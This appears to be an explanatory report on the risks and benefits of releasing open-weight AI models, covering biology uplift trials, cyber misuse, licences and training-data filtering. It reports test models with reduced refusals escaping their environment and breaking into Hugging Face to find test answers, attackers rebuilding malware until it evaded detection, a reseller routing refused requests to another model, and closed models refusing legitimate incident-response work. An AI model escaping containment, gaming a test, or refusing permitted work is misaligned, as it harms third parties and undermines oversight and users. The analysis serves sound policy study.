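Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, argue that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning such models take substantial compute and expertise. This is a fair point about fine-tuning, but a criminal group can afford to rent servers for GLM-5.2, and it does not need to fine-tune the model if someone else has already published a version without safeguards.

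### The trial with 153 novices

The difference between a model's test scores and a user's success matters most in biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do. One of METR's researchers helped run a trial of whether such a model would help a beginner in a real laboratory.

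Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though participants worked with a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, as an open-weight model would. Those judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

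The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models did not help more people finish, but this result depends on nine people, so it can't rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

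After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. Participants with AI models also got further before they stopped, and their completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. The improvement at growing cells is statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly, and it is one of several comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest.

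The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process. But they had only eight weeks, worked four hours a day, and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, had seats on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

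Later models might help novices more if the novices in this study failed because the models gave bad advice, but might not help much if they failed because they lacked hands-on skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, including about which pieces of DNA to use. Their comparison for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

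The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. This does not establish that a novice could succeed by following the advice, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. The trial's results apply to the models of mid-2025, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks.

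Novices gain much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using them to their full ability. A trained biologist could probably get more from the models, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, but the trial of novices did not test this.

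### From laboratory skill to an outbreak

Even a large uplift in the laboratory would not translate directly into deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to estimate how the two are related: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

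The median respondent gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. After learning the results of the trial, the 65 who answered again lowered this to 0.2%. When they imagined a new trial in which 25% of novices with AI models completed the core tasks and only 5% of the others did, their median rose to 0.7%. These forecasts imply that a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would roughly double the risk from the initial 0.3%. The risk probably rises less than the success rate partly because the question also covers accidents and outbreaks caused by trained people, which don't depend on novices' skill.

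These are opinions, and the middle half of the answers in the original survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Expertise also did little to help predict the trial's results. Virologists expected 40% of participants with AI models to finish, while superforecasters expected 16%, which was also too high. A developer that relies on expert opinion for the fourth step of its assessment should expect errors of this size.

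### Cyberattacks with closed and open models

In cybersecurity, investigators can study real attacks. Anthropic's September threat report describes Russian spies, whom it links to the known group Midnight Blizzard, targeting more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The spies used Claude to run much of their operation. When a security product detected their malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it escaped detection. An affiliate of an extortion gang broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

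The spies were skilled before they used Claude, so they mainly gained speed and persistence. Anthropic measures uplift in such cases by speed, scale and depth, but marginal risk depends on a comparison with what the same people would have achieved with another tool, which Anthropic can't observe.

Attackers have used open-weight models too. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands, then ran them on the victim's computer. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group APT28. The software reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so a company could in principle have seen the requests and blocked them. No outside company could have done that if the attackers had run the model on their own server.

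A count of published cases will make closed models look worse than they are, because their developers keep records that investigators can search. Some attackers use both open and closed models. In one of the weapons cases in Anthropic's report, a Chinese military researcher used Claude alongside a model hosted on an internal network, and Anthropic could see only the conversations with Claude.

Attackers already reach closed models with stolen keys and through resellers, so it would be wrong to estimate the harm an open release would add by comparing it with perfectly guarded closed models. Kapoor and colleagues make the same point.

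### Claude and biological weapons research

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". All five involved working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, and the company does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

The case that Anthropic investigated most fully began with a blocked request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military research institute make the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude. The platform's developers had built a way to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them.

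The safeguards did less in the other cases. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged this help mostly clerical. A customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on relatives of smallpox. Two projects on venoms and toxins went ahead largely unimpeded, because Anthropic had designed its biology filter to stop novices from making known weapons, not professionals from studying new compounds.

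*AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it disrupted every operation it described. But the operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days and continued under new identities. Anthropic also could not see all of the activity, because some of the traffic went through services that keep no record of conversations.

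Keeping models closed doesn't prevent misuse, but it lets developers notice some of it, ban accounts and warn governments. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells closed models and recommends giving vetted users access to the most sensitive abilities. That interest gives little reason to doubt the cases themselves, since they show Anthropic's own safeguards failing. But the cases are weak evidence of added danger, because the scientists already had training and several had laboratories. Claude probably saved them time more than it gave them knowledge they couldn't have gained otherwise.

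### Sexual abuse imagery

Making a sexual image of a child, or of an adult who has not consented, is itself harmful. It requires no laboratory, no access to a victim's network and no special skill, so the capability leads to harm much more directly than in biology, and the evidence of harm is correspondingly stronger.

Before AI image models, making synthetic sexual images of children took skill with image editing software. Once someone has fine-tuned an openly released image model to make them, people with no expertise can use it. Casper and colleagues found that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making these images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The count does not show which model produced each video. Better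 detection may explain part of the rise but is unlikely to explain most of an increase this large.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that stopping the spread of the underlying models was no longer feasible, but they thought it was still possible to act against versions made specifically for abuse and against the sites that distribute the images. This harm was assessed too late for a decision about release to matter, because by the time the evidence was clear, the weights were already on too many private machines.

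### When each release moves the baseline

OpenAI justified publishing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with models that were already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this approach is "based on a moving target". Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release adds 10% to the risk that existed just before it, five releases multiply the original risk by:

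1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

The total has risen by 61%, although none of the five developers added more than 10%. The trial with 153 novices would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success, so a test of similar size would almost certainly miss a 10% increase. All five developers could therefore honestly report finding no significant difference.

The usual reply is that comparing a new model with existing ones is the right way to decide whether to release it. If an equally dangerous model is already public and nobody can recall it, withholding another protects almost no one. The increases in risk also don't have to compound, because two similar models may help the same attackers with the same tasks, in which case the second adds little. Defences also improve between releases. If they cut the risk by 5% after each release, it rises by about 25% over five releases instead of 61%.

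This reply is sound for a single release, but it leaves nobody responsible for the total harm that all releases add. The choice of baseline changes what is measured, and Kapoor and colleagues allow baselines other than the present situation.

| Baseline or limit | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Best comparable model already public | What this release changes | Small increases accumulate |
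| Fixed date, such as January 2025 | How far the total risk has risen | Counts earlier developers' releases against the latest one |
| Limit on the cumulative increase | When the total becomes unacceptable | Someone has to divide the allowance among rival developers |
| The same model behind a monitored service | What publishing the weights adds | Depends on how well the monitoring works |

Suppose a government set a cumulative limit of 25% above a fixed baseline. If each release brought a 10% increase, two would take the total to 21% and a third to 33%, so the third developer would have to wait or reduce its model's dangerous abilities. Developers would then have a reason to publish early, before others used up the allowance, and a developer in a country without the limit could ignore it. The limit would also be hard to enforce when the tests can't measure a 10% increase.

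A fixed baseline therefore seems more useful as a warning than as a test for each release. A government that sees the total rising can spend more on defences or demand stronger evidence from the next developer. The developer still has to compare its model with what attackers can already use, because only that comparison shows what releasing the model would change.

Developers can also argue that someone else will soon publish an equivalent model. If so, a release adds only the harm done in the meantime, so publishing four months earlier adds about four months of risk. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they cause the release they each predicted.

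### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

No one has publicly linked an open-weight model to an attack that killed large numbers of people. This is weak evidence that such models are safe, because rare events are usually absent from short records. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, three years would pass without one 97% of the time, and if it were 0.1% a year, 99.7% of the time. Three years without a catastrophe therefore hardly help to distinguish between the two risks, although one is ten times the other.

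The record also mostly covers weaker models. GLM-5.3's weights have been public only since August 2026, and a serious weapons project can take years. People could be misusing downloaded models now without anyone else knowing.

That possibility isn't evidence of danger, though, and a quiet record counts against extreme predictions. If the chance of a catastrophe were 50% a year, the chance of three quiet years in a row would be only 12.5%. People who fear a catastrophe need evidence for the steps that lead to one, such as novices succeeding in the laboratory or criminals breaking into better-defended systems.

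Records are much more informative about harms that happen every week, such as extortion and abusive images. If a release greatly increased these harms, the rise would probably show up in the counts within months, though it would be hard to prove which model caused it.

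## Counting the benefits of open access

Defenders of open-weight models often list the benefits without estimating any of them. Benefits deserve the same treatment as harms. For each group of users, the added benefit of a release is roughly:

added benefit = uses × (value with the model − value with the best alternative)

The best alternative to a newly released open-weight model may be an older open-weight model, a closed model or no AI at all. If a developer could provide the same benefit through a service it controls, that benefit is a reason to offer access but not to publish the weights.

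| Benefit | Who gains | Evidence of its size | Could a controlled service provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | Businesses and other paying users | About $1 billion or less realised in 2025; perhaps $25 billion possible | Partly, if closed developers compete |
| Defence against cyberattacks | Security teams | One well-documented case | Mostly, for teams approved in advance |
| Privacy | Anyone with data they can't share | No overall estimate | Sometimes, on the customer's own machines |
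| Local control and national independence | Firms that customise models, governments | No overall estimate | No, because someone else can withdraw it |
| Safety research | Researchers, and indirectly all users | Individual studies | For some kinds of study |
| A check on concentrated power | Everyone who depends on AI | No overall estimate | No |

### Savings and competition

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of savings. It covers May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software and has since signed an industry letter in favour of open weights.

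Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter. Their average price, weighted by usage, was $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. Nagle and Yue attribute most of this gap to competition. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, but only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

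To estimate possible savings, they looked each week for closed models that an open model beat on both price and test scores. They then calculated what would happen if every user of those closed models switched. Spending on OpenRouter would fall by 57% to 80%, depending on the test and on how they chose the replacement, with a median of 70.6%. They applied the median to an estimate of the whole market for 2025:

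$35.1 billion × 0.706 ≈ $24.8 billion

Users could have saved $24.8 billion by switching to open models, but open models did not actually save them that much. Nagle and Yue estimated that users of open models would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year for the cheapest closed models that performed as well, partly because few people used open models and partly because some closed models are cheap too. Customers could therefore get some of the $24.8 billion in savings by moving to a cheaper closed model.

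The estimated saving of $24.8 billion would rise to $42.6 billion with the largest estimate of the market's size and the same median rate. Both figures assume that test scores measure what customers want, and that OpenRouter, with about 1% of the market or less, is typical of the rest. But customers may have good reasons to stay with a closed model, such as the cost of adapting their software or the wish for a supplier they can hold liable, in which case the true saving is smaller. Most of the saving is also a transfer from AI companies to their customers. A decision-maker therefore shouldn't compare $24.8 billion directly with an estimate of damage from misuse.

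The study also doesn't count models that people run on their own machines, fine-tuned models, or what other developers learn from published weights. Nagle and Yue think these benefits could be worth more than the savings they measured. Cheap open models probably also hold down the price of closed ones.

The usage shares date from mid-2025, and stronger open-weight models have appeared since, so the shares for 2026 may be quite different. Surveys of adoption give a much higher figure because they count a company that uses an open model for one small task the same as a company that uses only open models. PyTorch, an open-source project that makes software for building AI models, cites Meta-commissioned research by the Linux Foundation, which found that about 63% of companies use open models.

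The savings will continue only if companies keep publishing models. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term gains from openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so companies that publish must expect longer-term returns. If they become unwilling to wait for those returns, they could publish fewer models even without government restrictions.

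### How Hugging Face investigated an attack

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the largest host of open-weight models. OpenAI (2026) says it was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could attack software, and had reduced their refusals for the test. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one program that connected their test environment to the outside and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

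Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI to help reconstruct what the attacker had done. Its staff first sent the material to leading closed models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

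The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days, and the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, stayed within the company.

Hugging Face benefits commercially from a story in which an open model succeeds where closed ones fail. But OpenAI, which sells closed models, confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies' teams made contact. The size of the benefit is less clear, because the time saved is measured against doing the work without AI. The added benefit of open weights is the difference between what skilled staff did with GLM-5.2 and what they could have done with a closed model that helped with part of the job. Hugging Face said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

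### Whether verified access would have been enough

Closed developers can relax their safeguards for users whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic had such a programme in July, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Security professionals could apply to have some blocks lifted, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days. The programme did not cover Fable, and applicants had to let Anthropic retain their data.

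If Hugging Face had applied on Monday 13 July, the last day of the attack, it could have expected an answer by Wednesday, too late for an emergency. Even approval might not have solved the problem, since the programme's examples of permitted work included building and testing attacks but not investigating them.

Anthropic has since changed the programme. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a tier for defenders, introduced in October, that explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis. The target is still two days, and approved users may still meet some refusals. Most must still accept data retention, although Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI has a similar programme and added Hugging Face to it after the attack.

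A company that already had approval could now probably do most of such an investigation with a closed model. It would still have to send stolen credentials to an outsider, though it could replace them first so that they no longer worked. It would also have to trust that its access would last. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders protested in June when a US government order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an industry post-mortem of the Hugging Face attack, concluded on the website of the training organisation SANS that a tested model is a fallback and an exception process is not.

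His advice is a good reason for security teams to keep a capable open-weight model ready, but a weaker reason to publish every new one. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the log, even though it was about a month old at the time and several months behind the best closed models. The newest model is more useful to a team that wants to find unknown flaws before attackers do.

### Privacy, control and national independence

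Hugging Face also needed privacy, because its log contained working credentials. A closed developer can sometimes meet this need by installing its model on the customer's premises. Google, for instance, sells a version of Gemini that runs on a customer's site without an internet connection. This may suit a bank or a ministry, but a small clinic is less likely to be able to afford it.

The Cato Institute illustrates local control with the film-maker Ben Affleck, who used open-weight models with his own dataset for a recent film project. Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune their models, but the developer decides what changes to allow and when to retire the model. A studio with its own copy can keep using the same version until the film is finished.

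AI Singapore, a national research programme, has sought some independence by building on foreign open-weight models. It makes its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages by further training models from companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba. No American or Chinese authority can switch off the copies it already has. But AI Singapore still depends on foreign companies to publish better models.

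### Research that needs the weights

Some safety research can be done well through a controlled service. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code, ran their main experiments on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to the model's weights.

Researchers did need the weights to find out what had changed inside such a model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in an open-weight Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and found an internal pattern associated with the bad behaviour. Suppressing it reduced the behaviour, even in versions of the model that they had fine-tuned on different data.

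CrowdStrike needed the weights to test DeepSeek-R1 without the filters in DeepSeek's online service affecting the results. Published weights also let other researchers repeat a study years later, after a company would have retired a closed model.

Much of this work doesn't need the most capable models. Anyone could already download the Qwen model in the 2025 study, and researchers will go on using it even if later models aren't released openly. But researchers can't study every question on small models. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment, planted behaviour survived safety training best in the largest models. Developers could give selected researchers supervised access to the weights of such models, as they already do with some government testers. The developer would then have some control over who studies its product and what they may publish. However, some open research has made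 safeguards easier to remove.

### Open weights as a check on power

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing mass concentration of power. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports her view in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

The argument depends on users being able to leave. A company that holds a capable model can refuse a provider's prices or conditions, and a citizen can keep using a model that the government would like to withdraw. Providers have to allow for this even if few people leave, so people who never download a model also benefit. How much they benefit depends on how good the open models are. In October, the eight highest-ranked models on one prominent leaderboard were all closed, and open models were a few months behind. An open model would therefore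 offer little protection against a provider that controlled a capability that only the newest models had.

Seger's earlier work shows the limits of the argument. *Democratising AI* (2023), written with several colleagues, distinguishes between letting more people use AI, develop it, profit from it and govern it. Publishing weights mainly helps with use and development. The developer still decides alone whether to publish, even though the public bears part of the risk. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger and others, concludes that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and looks for other ways to share the benefits.

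The need for hardware also limits the benefits of open access. Users who can't afford the two eight-chip servers that GLM-5.2 needs have to rent them, so publishing a model transfers some power from its developer to cloud companies and chip makers. Customers who can choose among sixteen hosts are still better off than those who must accept a single seller's terms. But publishing a weaker model does nothing to restrain a government or company that keeps a stronger one for itself.

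The Cato Institute is more worried about state power. It argues that officials who favour one kind of model over another may gain the ability to interfere with people's access to information and services. Open models also give people a choice if they disagree with a large company about what a model should say. And restrictions could stop American developers from producing competitive open models while demand for them grows at home and abroad. These arguments don't depend on any particular estimate of savings. Cato is less persuasive on the risks, because it treats openness as one product feature among others and doesn't address the fact that a release is permanent. It also wrongly says that Claude attacked Hugging Face.

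### The industry letter of July 2026

Technology companies made many of these arguments in an open letter published on 24 July. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a Chinese model nearly as capable as the best American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The letter had 25 signatories on the first day (Lichtenberg, 2026), 77 by 27 July, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes the text and the list of signatories.

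The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that with open weights, many researchers can find and fix weaknesses that the users of a closed model would never see. They ask policymakers to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers and to avoid "premature restrictions".

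The letter contains no figures. Its claims about cost and control fit the evidence, but its claim about defence supports giving access to defenders, and verified access can provide much of that. The signatories also compare open models to open-source software, which many people inspect and repair. The comparison is weaker for misuse, because users of open-source software want the corrected version when programmers fix a flaw, while an attacker can keep the old version of a published model after researchers find that it is dangerous.

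Most signatories have a commercial interest in open models. The commentary site The State of AI points out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if a handful of providers serve everyone. Microsoft sells access to both closed and open models. Cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Together AI rent out computing power for running open models, and companies such as Comcast and Uber would benefit from lower prices as customers. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend after the letter appeared. Their support is a little more informative, because both sell mainly closed models and a ban on Chinese open models would have spared them competition. But both have also published open-weight models, and they gave up little by signing.

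### Dario Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on the company's website, denying that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control.

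Amodei also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because those who misuse AI are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest concern is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression. Such a government does not need to publish the weights, so rules on release would not stop it.

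Amodei disagreed with the signatories about safety. He doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter mentions cyberattacks but not biology, and the Hugging Face case has no bearing on the speed of vaccine production. His claim about attackers is also uncertain, since nobody has shown that current models enable a novice to make a dangerous virus. He wants models to be tested before release to settle the question.

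Amodei proposed that the United States keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment out of China, that governments act against industrial-scale distillation, and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, undergo mandatory safety tests.

Anthropic was the only leading American developer not to sign, and it was preparing to go public at a valuation that could reach a trillion dollars, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The measures on chips and distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors whether or not they published their models. The tests would apply to Anthropic too, but they might be harder for open models to pass because developers of open models can't rely on monitoring users to reduce the risk. This difficulty would help Anthropic commercially, but it would also reflect a real difference between open and closed models.

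### How much one more release adds

The benefits of openness in general are much larger than the benefits of any single release. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on closed models at Nagle and Yue's average price. The same work would cost about $1,240 at the average price of open models. If a developer then published an equally good open model that was 20% cheaper to run, the cost would fall to about $990, a saving of about $250 a month. The developer could claim a saving of about $9,000 by comparing the new model with closed models instead.

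A developer that defends a release by pointing out that similar models are already public also shows that the release adds little benefit. The added risk and the added benefit aren't necessarily equally small, though. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 much more at building attacks on browser flaws than at other tasks. The older model may have been nearly as useful to many ordinary users, while attackers, and defenders who test their own software, gained a good deal.

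Users also lose less when a developer delays a model's release than when it refuses to release the model at all. If the release comes four months later, they go without the model's improvements over what they already had for those four months. This could still be serious for a security team under attack, but most businesses would hardly notice.

Judging each release separately can understate the benefits as well as the risks, because small effects add up across releases. One model may add little, but a steady supply keeps open models close enough to the frontier to hold down prices and give users an alternative to closed models. A government that rejected each release because it added little could end that supply without intending to. Existing copies would still work, but they would fall further behind each year.

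An assessor should therefore use the same baseline for benefits and harms. Measuring harm against a January 2025 baseline but benefit against last month's best open model would make almost any release look bad, and the reverse would make almost any release look good.

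## Choosing safeguards and a form of release

A developer that has estimated the harms and benefits of a release can do more than publish or withhold the weights. It can limit what the model learns, make the model harder to retrain, or control who gets it and when. The table lists the options roughly from least to most restrictive for users.

| Option | What it prevents | Cost to users | How it fails |
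|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | Misuse by companies with something to lose | Legal uncertainty | Attackers ignore the licence |
| Filters supplied with the weights | Accidents and casual misuse | Some harmless requests blocked | Users switch the filters off |
| Training that resists removal of safeguards | The cheapest retraining | Often some general ability | Slightly more retraining |
| Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training | Specialised knowledge in the model | Weaker help in neighbouring fields | Someone supplies the missing material |
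| Staged release | Attacks before defenders can prepare | A wait of weeks or months | The wait is too short, or defenders don't use it |
| Downloads for verified users | Anonymous access to the weights | An application, which some can't complete | One leaked copy |
| Access through a monitored service | Misuse that nobody can see or stop | Privacy and independence | False identities, or requests that get past the safeguards |
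| Access for selected partners, or no release | Misuse by the public | Most people get nothing | Theft, or a rival's equivalent model |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates measures of this kind. None guarantees safety, but the institute thinks they can reduce risk meaningfully, especially in combination. It considers the two most important to be leaving harmful material out of the training data, which lowers the risk, and auditing models with full access to their weights, which measures it. It also sees some value in supplying filters with the weights, because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated users, although anyone can disable them.

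### Licence conditions

Reports on GLM-5.3's licence differ partly because Z.ai uses two licences. GLM-5.2 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash have the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but GLM-5.3 has its own licence. The IT company noze read that licence and found that it follows the MIT licence almost word for word, with one added condition.

That condition, which Brand and Lambert (2026) quote in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, applies to companies that run a "Model as a Service business", meaning they let other people use or fine-tune a model. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review involves. According to noze, companies that only build the model into a specific product are exempt. Brand and Lambert object that the licence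 does not define "affiliates", although the Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines.

The condition therefore covers a few very large cloud companies. It has no effect on someone who runs the model privately, and Hugging Face's record for GLM-5.3 shows that anyone can download the weights without applying. Stricter terms would not stop attackers either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models. Some licence terms also serve commercial ends. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires companies that host the model for others to reach a commercial agreement with Moonshot.

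In *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*, an article on the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) considers hardware a more effective filter than the licence, since even the most heavily compressed version of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes. But he notes that a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 can just about load a much less compressed version. He argues that an attacker with that much money could already have paid $20 for access to a closed model, so the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest. He adds, however, that the release lets people run the model privately, where no provider can block them.

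### Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training

Removing knowledge from a trained model is hard, so some developers try to prevent the model from acquiring it. The best-known public test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, and for some of them they first filtered the training data to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of specialist terms to find suspect documents, then a classifier to choose which ones to drop. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

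To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with defences added after pre-training. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

Retraining on that scale takes 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs less than $20 at the rental price assumed earlier. A criminal group with a million dollars could pay for 50,000 times as much compute. The text may be harder to get than the compute, because 300 million tokens is more than 200 million words of specialist writing, and a novice would not know what to collect. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

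A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This is a serious weakness now that models can search the web. People who know nothing about a subject are worse at finding good sources and recognising bad ones, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. One kind of additional training stopped O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models from using dangerous passages in the prompt, but retraining could undo this effect.

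Later results are mixed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic report that filtering cut a model's score on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's small lead over chance. Rathi and Radford (2026) report a stronger effect in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual pieces of medical text instead of whole documents. Their largest model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Filtering worked better on larger models, but even the largest had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues, however, cite OpenAI's gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective.

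Filtering training data appears to work best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does much less to change a model's general behavior, such as its willingness to refuse requests, and it has worked poorly on narrower scientific topics.

Evo 2, a biological model that learns from DNA instead of text, is an example of a narrower exclusion. Brixi and colleagues (2025), at the Arc Institute and several universities, trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA but left out the viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. In their own tests, it did little better than chance at predicting how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses.

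*Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the exclusion held. After further training on viral sequences, Evo 2 became better at predicting viruses it had not seen. It also gained some ability to recognise mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The exclusion therefore partly failed, although the recovered ability was weak. Viral genomes are also easier to obtain than the specialist text in *Deep Ignorance*, because scientists share many of them in public databases.

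Filtering is least promising for cyberattacks, because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it. Z.ai has attributed GLM-5.3's cyber skills to general software engineering, though *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws. Z.ai acknowledges in its model card that the skills grew faster than it expected.

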